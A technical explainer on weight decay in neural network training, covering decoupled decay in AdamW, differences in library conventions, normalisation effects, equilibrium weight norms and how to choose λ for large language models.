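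Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, developed Rumelhart's penalty into weight elimination and used it to predict sunspots and currency exchange rates. They were inspired by minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest combined description of itself and its errors. Hinton and van Camp (1993) pointed out in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that ordinary weight decay has the same interpretation. With a code based on a Gaussian distribution of fixed width, the number of bits needed to describe the weights grows in proportion to the sum of their squares.

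### Krogh and Hertz's theory and experiment

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, explained the benefit for linear networks and found two separate effects.

Without weight decay, gradient descent leaves the starting weights unchanged along directions in which the training data contain no information, as in the earlier example with a single data point. Any positive weight decay gradually removes this leftover part, and very small weight decay leads almost exactly to the minimum-norm interpolator. This matters for networks because their weights normally start at random values instead of zero.

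Weight decay can also reduce the error caused by noise. Krogh and Hertz found that the best λ is the noise variance divided by the mean squared true weight, whatever the singular values of the data, which is the same as Foster's formula. In a case they plotted, with a noise variance of 0.2 and a mean squared weight of 1, the best λ greatly reduced the error, as it did in the double descent table above, where the ratio is the same.

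For non-linear networks, Krogh and Hertz approximated the network by a linear one near a solution, so their argument holds only close to that solution and for small errors in the targets. The argument also does not settle whether the smallest weights that fit the data are the best ones. They defended choosing the smallest weights on philosophical grounds, by appeal to Ockham's razor.

Their experiment used NetTalk, the task of pronouncing English words from their spelling. The network had 182 inputs, 40 hidden units, 26 outputs and about 8,400 weights. They trained it on 400 to 5,000 words for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on 1,000 others. With λ = 0.00008, the squared error on the test words was clearly lower than without weight decay, and the share of wrong sounds fell by a smaller proportion. The lowest test error reached at any point in training was also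 lower with weight decay, so stopping the unpenalised network early would not have matched it. Setting λ to 0.00005 or 0.0001 gave practically the same results.

### Why Adam needs a separate decay step

Adam, an optimiser that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. The update is

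w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since √v is roughly the typical size of the gradient, a weight seldom moves by much more than η in one step, however large its gradients are.

With plain gradient descent, it makes no difference whether the penalty is part of the loss or a separate shrinking of the weights. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that it does with Adam. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient λw enters m and v, and Adam divides it by √v along with everything else. Their alternative, AdamW, keeps the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks the weights directly:

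w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Suppose two weights both equal 1, their gradients are typically about 10 and 0.1 in size, and λ = 0.01. The penalty adds 0.01 to each gradient, which Adam then divides by about 10 or 0.1. The amounts by which each method shrinks the weights per step are:

| Typical gradient | L2 term in the gradient | Decoupled decay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001η | 0.01η |
| 0.1 | 0.1η | 0.01η |

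The L2 term shrinks the second weight 100 times as fast as the first. If a weight has no effect on the loss, the L2 term is its whole gradient, so Adam divides the term by its own size and λ cancels. The weight then starts moving towards zero by about η per step, whether λ is 0.01 or 0.0001.

Changing λ can't fix this, because the L2 term would need a different strength for each weight, in proportion to its typical gradient, to reproduce decoupled decay. If those gradients were fixed at sᵢ, decoupled decay would be equivalent to the penalty (λ/2)Σ sᵢwᵢ². In the example, the effective penalty strength is 0.1 for the first weight and 0.001 for the second. AdamW therefore penalises weights unequally, even though it removes the same fraction of each. A weight with large gradients needs the stronger penalty because Adam also scales down its gradient from the loss.

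Decoupled decay also limits how large a weight can become. Adam's own update is at most about η, while the decay step is ηλ|w|, so a weight whose magnitude exceeds 1/λ shrinks whatever its gradient is. With λ = 0.1, the limit is about 10. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, describe AdamW as minimising the loss with every weight confined between −1/λ and 1/λ, although they note that no one has proved that it converges to that solution.

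### The AdamW experiments and current use

Loshchilov and Hutter wanted to explain why Adam did worse on images than stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which follows a running average of the gradients without rescaling them. They trained a 26-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with many combinations of η and λ. With the L2 term in the gradient, Adam's best results were no better than with λ = 0. AdamW did better with all three learning-rate schedules they tried, and its best results were comparable to those of stochastic gradient descent.

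In runs of up to 1,800 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW's test error was 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms, both on CIFAR-10 and on 1.2 million ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. AdamW often reached a lower training loss, but its test error was also lower when the two methods had similar training losses, so faster optimisation does not explain the whole gain.

They also cite another group's results on classifying brain signals, where AdamW raised accuracy from 61.34% to 72.04% with one network and from 71.37% to 73.68% with another. That group used identical settings for Adam and AdamW. Since the same λ shrinks the weights by different amounts in each, the comparison doesn't show how well Adam would have done with its own best λ.

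AdamW is still a standard choice in 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for training large language models. Newer optimisers, including Lion and Muon, have kept the decoupled step. Lion uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, and Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole. But most language models are trained on far fewer repetitions of their data than the image networks were, so the image results do not explain why weight decay helps language models.

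### Whether the library multiplies λ by η

In the original AdamW, the decay step does not contain the base learning rate. It removes a fraction λ of each weight, times a multiplier that follows the learning-rate schedule. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* removes a fraction ηλ instead, and so does Optax, an optimisation library for JAX. MosaicML's *composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* follows the original paper. Their default settings are therefore hard to compare:

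| Library | Default λ | Multiplied by η? | Fraction removed per step at η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 0.01 | Yes | 0.00001 |
| Optax | 0.0001 | Yes | 0.0000001 |
| MosaicML | 0.00001 | No | 0.00001 |

The first and last defaults differ by a factor of 1,000 but have the same effect. optimi's *Fully Decoupled Weight Decay* works through the same conversion. Optax's default is numerically larger than MosaicML's, but its effect is 100 times weaker. Keras' *AdamW* defaults to 0.004, so anyone moving code between libraries should set λ explicitly.

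Copying a value of λ between the two conventions can ruin a run. If someone takes λ = 0.1 from a PyTorch recipe with η = 0.001 and uses it in a library that doesn't multiply by η, each step removes 10% of every weight instead of 0.01%. After 22 steps, decay has removed about nine tenths of each initial weight. No weight can stay much above 0.01, because at that size the decay cancels an update of 0.001. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A value of 0.00001 copied into PyTorch removes only about 0.1% of each weight over 100,000 steps, so the run has practically no weight decay.

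The convention also affects tuning. Loshchilov and Hutter found that decoupling made the best λ much less dependent on the learning rate η, so users could tune the two largely separately. Schaipp (2024), in *How to jointly tune learning rate and weight decay for AdamW*, tested this on a synthetic ridge regression with 200 examples and 1,000 coefficients. With the original convention, the best λ hardly depended on η. With PyTorch's convention, good settings kept the product ηλ roughly constant. Schaipp therefore recommends halving λ when doubling the learning rate in PyTorch, and reports that this also worked well for an image model on ImageNet.

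The name `weight_decay` can mislead. In PyTorch's plain `Adam`, this argument adds an L2 term to the gradient, as a user pointed out in the forum thread *Weight_decay in torch.Adam*. *AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) used values of 0.000001 to 0.00001 with Adam and 0.01 to 0.1 with AdamW for language models of the same size. The gap is plausible because Adam divides the L2 term by the typical size of the gradient. At a gradient of 0.0001, an L2 strength of 0.00001 shrinks a weight as fast as AdamW's decoupled decay of 0.1.

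In TensorFlow's add-on version of AdamW, the user schedules the learning rate and the decay separately. If the learning rate falls to a hundredth of its initial value while the decay stays constant, the updates can offset the decay only on weights 100 times smaller than before, and the network may lose much of what it has learned.

### Which parameters to exempt

Most recipes apply weight decay to the weight matrices but not to the biases or the gains of normalisation layers. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum, so it plays the same role as the intercept in ridge regression. Shrinking it pulls the unit towards an arbitrary origin, and a bias can't by itself make the output more sensitive to noise in the input. Networks also have few biases to overfit with. In Krogh and Hertz's network, 66 of about 8,400 parameters were biases.

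A normalisation layer rescales a group of values to a standard size and then multiplies each by a learned gain, which normally starts at 1. Decay pulls the gain towards 0, where it would switch the signal off, although the neutral value is 1. (The weights that feed into such layers are a different matter, because their size may not affect the output at all.)

Practice varies more for embeddings, the vectors a language model stores for each token (a word or word fragment). A rare token's vector gets a gradient from the loss only when the token occurs, but standard AdamW shrinks it at every step. If ηλ is 0.0001 and the token appears once every 10,000 steps, its vector loses about 63% of its length between appearances, not counting updates from Adam's running averages.

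PyTorch's AdamW decays every parameter it receives, so the user has to put any that should not be decayed in a separate group with λ = 0. Optax has a `mask` argument for the same purpose.

### Checking the setting

A single training step can reveal which convention a library uses. Set one weight to 1 and its gradient to exactly 0, take the first step with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, and read the weight:

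| Method | Weight after one step |
|---|---|
| AdamW, λ multiplied by η | 0.9999 |
| Adam with an L2 term in the gradient | 0.999 |
| AdamW, λ not multiplied by η | 0.9 |

A plot of the weights' norm against the training step shows most other mistakes. The biases and gains should have their own curves, since a steady fall in the gains from 1 suggests that they aren't exempt from decay. If the norm of the weight matrices collapses in the first few dozen steps and the loss stalls, λ is probably missing its factor of η. If the norm falls sharply only when the learning rate drops, the decay isn't following the learning-rate schedule.

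Weight decay that is too weak produces a curve almost identical to a run with λ = 0. Multiplying ηλ by the number of steps gives a rough check, because a result far below 1 means weight decay has had little time to act. Comparing 986-million-parameter language models, Chen and colleagues found that training without decay lowered the loss faster in the middle of the run but ended with a higher loss and the largest norm, while tuned AdamW ended with the smallest norm. A good loss halfway through therefore does not justify turning weight decay off.

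### Decaying some weights more than others

Ordinary weight decay shrinks a weight even when the loss gradient pushes it away from zero. Chen and colleagues proposed cautious weight decay, which applies the decay only when the optimiser's update is already moving the weight towards zero. For a weight of 1 with λ = 0.1, suppose Adam's update would raise the weight by 0.5η. AdamW raises it by 0.4η, and the cautious version raises it by the full 0.5η. If Adam's update would lower the weight by 0.5η, both versions lower it by 0.6η.

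With ordinary decay, training settles where the loss gradient balances the decay, which is usually not a minimum of the loss itself. With the cautious version, training can settle at such a minimum. Where many settings of the weights are equally good, training moves along them towards smaller weights.

Chen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model, OLMo-1B, on 100 billion tokens. The table shows the loss on held-out text:

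| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Tuned ordinary decay | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| Cautious decay | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Decay skipped at random | 2.82 | 2.73 |

The last row is a control that skipped decay as often as the cautious version did, but for randomly chosen weights. It shows that applying less decay does not by itself produce the gain. Surprisingly, the control's losses are higher than those for both tuned decay and no decay. Skipping decay at random should act much like using a smaller λ, so one would expect losses between the two.

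The gain was much smaller in a model with 338 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, where cautious decay lowered AdamW's loss from 3.0136 to 3.0059. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of three image models trained with AdamW by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. It adds no new setting to tune, and in the 338-million-parameter model the best λ was practically the same as for ordinary decay, so trying it takes little more than one extra run. At least one other library, Burn, includes it as an option, according to Docs.rs.

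AlphaDecay, a method from He et al., varies the decay between weight matrices. Every 500 steps, it computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each matrix W and measures how much a few large eigenvalues dominate. It gives less decay to matrices with strong dominance, on the view that they have learned useful features. In the paper's language models, these were mostly the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. Other matrices received up to three or five times the base λ.

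They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. With Adam and the best of three λ values for each method, the results were:

| Parameters | No decay | Uniform decay | AlphaDecay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 33.23 | 32.39 | 31.56 |
| 135 million | 24.60 | 22.99 | 22.55 |
| 350 million | 18.62 | 16.74 | 16.66 |
| 1 billion | 16.11 | 14.66 | 14.55 |

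AlphaDecay's improvement over uniform decay falls from 2.6% in the smallest model to less than 1% in the two largest. With AdamW at λ = 0.1, AlphaDecay lowered perplexity from 31.95 to 31.20 in the 60-million-parameter model and from 23.32 to 22.66 in the 135-million-parameter model. However, uniform decay was still improving at 0.1, the largest value tried, so a stronger uniform decay might have closed part of the gap. A finer search with Adam at 135 million parameters is more convincing because the best λ for uniform decay, 0.000009, was inside the range searched. AlphaDecay's best perplexity was still lower, at 22.73 compared with 23.08.

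In the one-billion-parameter model, a well-chosen uniform λ accounts for 1.45 points of the 1.56-point improvement over training without decay, so someone with a limited budget should tune the uniform λ first.

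## What weight decay changes when a network has normalisation layers

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a group of values to a standard size. The weights that feed into such a layer can shrink or grow without affecting the network's output, so weight decay can't restrain them the way a ridge penalty does. Removing weight decay still usually makes the network worse.

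Batch normalisation takes one unit's weighted sums for all the examples in a training step, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and shift. If the sums for three examples are 2, 4 and 6, their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 1.63, so the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Halving the unit's weights changes the sums to 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82, and the normalised values stay the same. Layer normalisation instead takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer for a single example, so its output stays the same only if every weight in the matrix shrinks by the same factor.

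Weights are scale-invariant if multiplying them all by any positive constant c leaves the output, and so the loss, unchanged:

L(cw) = L(w)

An L2 penalty has no regularising effect on such weights, as van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. Halving w cuts the penalty to a quarter but doesn't change the function. In the vat example, ridge regression avoided −8 and 10 because a smaller pair fitted nearly as well. But in a normalised layer, every function is available at any norm, so the penalty can't favour one function over another. The output layer is an exception, because it normally has no normalisation after it.

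### The effective learning rate

The size of scale-invariant weights still affects how they train. Moving w directly outwards or inwards doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Differentiating both sides of L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w also gives

c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)

so the gradient is proportional to 1/‖w‖. If the weights are twice as long, a step of plain gradient descent is half as long, and it has to turn a vector of twice the length. The direction of the weights, which is all that matters to the function, then changes only a quarter as much. Van Laarhoven therefore defined the effective learning rate as η/‖w‖². For Adam, whose updates are about η in size whatever the gradient is, it is η/‖w‖.

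Without decay, each step of plain gradient descent adds −ηg to w, where the gradient g is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, this raises ‖w‖² by η²‖g‖², so the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate falls even if η is constant. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises the effective learning rate.

Van Laarhoven tested this with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With stochastic gradient descent, the best learning rate η was inversely proportional to the weight decay coefficient λ. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to length one after every step, λ had almost no effect on the test error unless λ was very large.

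Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, measured how much of the benefit comes from the effective learning rate. On CIFAR-100, weight decay raised the test accuracy of two batch-normalised networks by 3.8 to 4.9 percentage points, with both Adam and stochastic gradient descent. Nearly all of the gain came from decaying the layers with batch normalisation, even though the penalty could constrain the function only through the output layer. Decaying the output layer had little effect. Without decay, the effective learning rate of the first layer fell by a factor of 10 in the first 50 epochs.

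They then trained a network without decay but rescaled each layer after every epoch to the norm it had in the run with decay. Rescaling changes the effective learning rate but not the network's predictions. It closed almost all of the gap in accuracy, and adding decay to the output layer closed the rest. *Norm matters* (2018) reports a similar result for another network on CIFAR-10, where correcting the learning rate gave about the same accuracy throughout training as weight decay did.

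Zhang and colleagues' other two mechanisms concern K-FAC, an optimiser that divides the gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature. In networks without normalisation, decay under K-FAC acts roughly as a penalty on how strongly the output responds to changes in the input. In one network, decay cut a measure of this sensitivity from 498 to 51 under K-FAC, but only from 564 to 142 under stochastic gradient descent. In networks with normalisation, decay keeps the weights small enough for the curvature to affect K-FAC's updates. K-FAC adds a constant to the diagonal of the curvature matrix, much as Levenberg did. As the weights grow, the curvature shrinks, until the constant outweighs it and K-FAC behaves like plain gradient descent.

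### Trading decay for a rising learning rate

For a scale-invariant loss, weight decay is interchangeable with a learning rate that rises exponentially. Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, proved this. Each decay step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, which raises the effective learning rate by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ)². One can leave out the shrinking and raise the learning rate by the same factor instead. Without momentum, the learning rate at step t becomes

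η(1 − ηλ)^(−2t−1)

The two runs then compute the same function at every step, and their weights differ only by a common factor. If ηλ is 0.0001, the learning rate grows about 7.4-fold over 10,000 steps.

Li and Arora also covered momentum and learning rates that drop in stages. They trained a 32-layer network with standard settings, except that they replaced weight decay with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and rose by 48% per epoch. At that pace, the rate passes 30 million within 50 epochs. The weights also grew exponentially, but training behaved as it did with ordinary weight decay.

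When every trained weight is scale-invariant, a run with exploding weights provably gives the same network as a run with weight decay, so it is hard to see weight decay as a limit on complexity in that case. If the output layer or the normalisation gains are also trained, decay on those parameters can still constrain the function.

### The equilibrium norm under AdamW

Weight decay and gradient updates eventually balance. Take a weight matrix W with K rows and C columns, trained with AdamW, and suppose that the updates are uncorrelated with one another and with the weights. Each entry moves by about η per step, so an update has a squared norm of η²KC. It is perpendicular to W on average, so the squared norms add. Decay multiplies ‖W‖² by (1 − ηλ)², which is nearly 1 − 2ηλ. After one step,

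‖W‖² becomes (1 − 2ηλ)‖W‖² + η²KC

The norm stays constant when the shrinkage, 2ηλ‖W‖², equals the growth, η²KC:

‖W‖ = √(ηKC/(2λ))

Dividing the size of an update, η√(KC), by this norm shows that each step changes the weights by a fraction √(2ηλ).

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the fraction is 1.4% per step. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns settles at a norm of about 71, so a typical weight has magnitude about 0.07. A perpendicular step of 1.4% lengthens the matrix by 0.01%, and decay removes the same amount. Decay removes more than the updates add when the norm is above equilibrium, and less when it is below.

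Doubling η and halving λ doubles the equilibrium norm but leaves the fractional change in the weights per step the same. Once the norm of scale-invariant weights has settled, η and λ therefore act as a single setting, which explains why good settings in PyTorch tend to share the same product ηλ. In the original AdamW, decay removes a fraction λ of the weights at each step, so the fractional change per step at equilibrium depends on λ alone.

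Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived this balance for the weights of a single unit and named the steady state after the constant average angle by which the weights turn. Their constant depends on several assumptions:

- Noise from the random choice of examples dominates the gradients, so the weights follow a random walk.
- The learning rate is constant, and training has run long enough for the starting norm to stop mattering.
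- Adam's ε is too small to matter.

Adam's momentum also changes the step size. Its running average m usually keeps 90% of its old value at each step (β₁ = 0.9), which averages out much of the noise and makes each update smaller. But every gradient goes on contributing to later updates, and its total contribution is as large as without momentum. The equilibrium norm is therefore the same, while the change per step becomes

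√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

With β₁ = 0.9, the 1.4% falls to about 0.32%, but successive steps now point in similar directions, so the weights still move about as far over many steps.

The prediction held up well in practice, even though real gradients are not pure noise. Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image network with stochastic gradient descent and a GPT-2 language model with AdamW, using constant learning rates. In both, the rotation of the scale-invariant layers approached the predicted value. The output layer of the ResNet-50, which isn't scale-invariant, rotated more slowly. Its gradient had a component along the weights that partly cancelled the decay.

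Kosson and colleagues tested whether rotation accounts for the benefit by modifying AdamW. Their version holds the norm of each unit's weights constant, so the weights don't shrink, and rotates them by the predicted angle on average.

| Task | AdamW with decay | AdamW without decay | Fixed norm and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-tiny on ImageNet, accuracy | 72.1% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
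| GPT-2 on web text, loss | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |

The ImageNet result needed light tuning, and without that tuning, accuracy was 71.3%. On a small translation task, AdamW did equally well with and without weight decay, because λ was too low for the weights to reach equilibrium during the run.

Equal rotation may also explain why AdamW beats Adam with an L2 term in the gradient. With the L2 term, the equilibrium depends on the size of the gradients, which differs between layers. In a ResNet-18 trained with the L2 term, the fastest layers turned about 30 times as fast as the slowest, while under AdamW all layers turned at similar rates. Forcing the layers to turn at the same rate roughly closed the accuracy gap between the two methods.

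The learning rate η also matters separately from the product ηλ. Biases and gains usually have no decay, so the size of their updates depends on η alone. When Kosson and colleagues varied η and λ but kept the product at 0.0005, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell if η was so high that the biases changed rapidly or so low that they hardly moved.

Learning-rate schedules complicate the picture further, since the norm follows them with a delay. According to *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026), the squared norm approaches its equilibrium at a rate of 2ηλ per step. Suppose η drops from 0.001 to 0.0001 with λ = 0.1. The equilibrium norm falls by about two thirds, but it takes some 50,000 steps for the squared norm to cover 63% of the distance. Until then, the weights are too long and turn more slowly than the formula predicts. (The related averaging timescale, 1/(ηλ), matters when choosing λ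 for a language model.)

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) give the norm for a whole matrix, without the factor of 2, in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They use it to explain when a learning rate tuned on a small model also suits a larger one.

### Equal norms with different test errors

Few networks are exactly scale-invariant, so the effective learning rate can't fully explain what weight decay does. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for an explanation that also covers ordinary networks. They trained ResNet-18 image networks with plain stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using a large learning rate in some runs and a small one in others. After 250 epochs, they lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in every run.

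Runs with the same λ ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and therefore the same penalised loss. Only runs that started with a large learning rate reached the lowest test errors, so neither the norm nor the penalised loss can explain the differences in test error.

Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights usually lower this loss further by making the network more confident. Without decay, the weights grow, and both the loss and the gradients of individual examples approach zero. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from differences between those gradients, so it disappears too. Weight decay limits the norm of the weights, so with a large learning rate the loss levels off above zero and the noise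 persists.

The noise, in turn, should steer training towards particular solutions. An example's gradient is the slope of its loss multiplied by the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the weights. These derivatives form the Jacobian, J. (Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity measure uses derivatives with respect to the input instead.) Where J is large, the noise is large as well. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the average network along the noisy path is a stationary point of

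L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J(w)‖²

where σ² measures the strength of the noise. It depends on both η and λ, because together they set the level at which the loss stabilises. On this account, decay improves generalisation mainly by keeping the last term active.

They tested the conjecture on Tiny-ImageNet with many combinations of η and λ, using a running average of the weights to approximate the average network. As ηλ increased, the noise grew stronger and the norm of the Jacobian fell. Combinations with the same ηλ had similar test errors, and the error was lowest when ηλ was about 0.005. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, they held scale-invariant networks at a fixed norm. The learning rate still affected the test error, which was lowest at an intermediate value.

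The evidence for the Jacobian's role is weaker than the evidence that the norm isn't enough. When the product rose past its best value, the Jacobian norm kept falling while the test error rose, so a smaller Jacobian is not always better. When D'Angelo and colleagues lowered the learning rate at the end instead of averaging the weights, the ordering of the runs by Jacobian norm no longer matched the prediction. They suggest that lowering the rate changes the noise, and they do not prove the conjecture.

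### Many passes and one pass

Weight decay also helps when there is almost no overfitting to prevent. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million images similar to those in CIFAR-10. They kept the amount of training the same for every subset, so the networks made 500 passes over the smallest subset, which had 10,000 images, and one pass over the full set.

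With 500 passes, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly when decay was used, but decay lowered the test error. With one pass, every image was new when the network saw it, and the generalisation gap disappeared. Decay still improved accuracy slightly, apparently by making training faster.

Large language models are usually closer to the one-pass case. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text with λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The generalisation gap was close to zero even without decay, but training with either positive value gave a lower final *training* loss. A penalty that only restrained the model should raise the training loss, so the benefit must come from better optimisation.

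They confirmed this by training without decay while adjusting the learning rate at each step so that the effective rate, η/‖w‖, matched that of a run with decay. The loss followed the same curve as in that run throughout training. A higher effective learning rate moves the model away from its starting point faster, but it also adds noise. The noise is why runs with decay tend to have a higher loss in the middle of training, as in Chen and colleagues' comparison. When the schedule lowers the learning rate, the noise subsides and the faster progress becomes visible in the loss.

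The match worked only with 32-bit numbers, so in practice a schedule can't fully replace weight decay. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format standard for training language models, the adjusted run diverged midway. The format stores 7 bits of a number's fraction instead of 23, so neighbouring values differ by up to 0.8%. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained GPT-2 in bfloat16 on longer stretches of text, with an ordinary schedule and a learning rate of 0.001. All three runs without decay diverged late in training and did not recover, while training with decay was stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented divergence but slowed training.

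From these results, their abstract concludes that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", though the final section says "seldom". Their experiments support a narrower claim. The image networks with equal norms also had equal λ but different learning rates. Comparing them shows that something other than the norm affects generalisation, but not that the norm has no effect. The language-model runs had almost no generalisation gap for decay to reduce. In later experiments that repeated a limited data set many times, strong decay did reduce overfitting.

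### Loss spikes from strong decay

Strong decay can also destabilise training. In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens with AdamW, using λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. The training loss spiked more often at higher λ. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, strong decay caused spikes with batch or layer normalisation, but not without normalisation.

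The cause is the curvature of the loss. The gradient with respect to scale-invariant weights is proportional to 1/‖w‖, and differentiating once more shows that the curvature is proportional to 1/‖w‖². Halving the weights therefore makes the loss four times as sharply curved, although the network's output hasn't changed. On a parabola with curvature h, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. Writing ρ for the largest curvature at a norm of one, this gives a critical norm of

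√(ηρ/2)

With η = 0.01 and ρ = 50, for example, the critical norm is 0.5. At that norm the curvature is 50/0.25 = 200, so ηh = 2. Weights become unstable if their norm decays below 0.5.

Crossing this limit doesn't always raise the loss, because the gradient may not point in the most sharply curved direction. Li and colleagues therefore also defined a spike boundary, which uses the curvature along the gradient. In their small normalised networks, the large spikes coincided with periods when a layer's norm stayed below this boundary. Each layer has its own boundary, which can help locate the source of a spike. In the ResNet-50, some layers crossed their boundaries much more readily than others.

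The theory is only approximate for the language model, which is not exactly scale-invariant and is trained with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Li and colleagues found that the sharpest curvature in a smaller Transformer was concentrated in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Exempting those blocks from decay in the 187-million-parameter model made spikes rarer and lowered the training loss. But λ values of 0.5 and 1 are five and ten times the typical 0.1, and by the equilibrium formula, λ = 1 makes the weights turn about three times as fast as λ = 0.1 does. Someone who sees spikes at such high values should probably try a lower λ before exempting the feed-forward blocks.

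In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) question whether the equilibrium is stable. They derived an exact formula for how the effective learning rate changes at each step of gradient descent with weight decay. Decay raises the rate by a constant factor, and the growth of the weights lowers it by an amount that depends on the gradient. These effects cancel when a step changes the weights by a fraction of about √(2ηλ), as in the derivation for AdamW. But they proved that this balance is unstable in a normalised linear regression without noise, where small deviations grow and training keeps cycling instead of settling.

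This is compatible with the steady norms that Kosson and colleagues measured. Without noise, the gradients vanish as the fit improves, and nothing opposes the decay. The weights shrink until a step overshoots, the large gradients that follow lengthen them again, and the cycle can repeat. In ordinary training, noise opposes the decay by lengthening the weights even when the fit is good. Amin and colleagues also found that Adam corrects itself more weakly than stochastic gradient descent, because its effective learning rate is inversely proportional to the weight norm rather than to its square.

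Another option is to fix the norm directly instead of using decay to control it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) rescale each weight matrix to its initial norm after every step and also fix the size of the update relative to that norm. The learning rate then directly sets how fast the weights change direction. They apply this method, Hyperball, to the matrices inside the attention and feed-forward blocks. Embeddings and gains keep an ordinary Adam update, because their size can carry information.

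In language models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20% to 30% more tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball ended with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. This comparison changed both the optimiser and the treatment of the norm, and Wen and colleagues chose the settings by hand, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from holding the norm fixed.

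## Setting weight decay for a large language model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of which it sees only once, so λ matters mainly for how the weights move, not for preventing overfitting. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, lists three large open models that used the typical λ of 0.1 with the Muon optimiser:

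| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Peak η | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 0.00025 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights (the active parameters) for each token. A λ of 0.1 can't suit every run, because its effect depends on the learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

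### Weights as a moving average of updates

Write u for Adam's rescaled update, m/(√v + ε). A step of AdamW, in PyTorch's convention, is then

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, rewrote this as

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ · (−u/λ)

The new w is a weighted average of the old w and −u/λ, with coefficients 1 − ηλ and ηλ. Repeating this at every step makes w an exponential moving average of past updates, like the averages Adam keeps of the gradients.

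Each later step multiplies an update by 1 − ηλ, so after k steps its remaining contribution has a size of

η(1 − ηλ)ᵏ ≈ ηe^(−kηλ)

After 1/(ηλ) steps, 37% of an update is left in the weights, and after 3/(ηλ) steps, 5% is left. The averaging timescale, 1/(ηλ), is therefore roughly the number of recent steps whose updates make up the current weights. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, it is 10,000 steps. For the three models in the table, it is 40,000 or 50,000 steps at the peak learning rate.

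The initial weights fade at the same rate. With a timescale of 10,000 steps and a constant learning rate, 61% of each initial weight remains after 5,000 steps and almost none after 100,000. A short timescale leaves more noise in the weights because it averages over fewer batches. A long one keeps updates from when the model was much worse.

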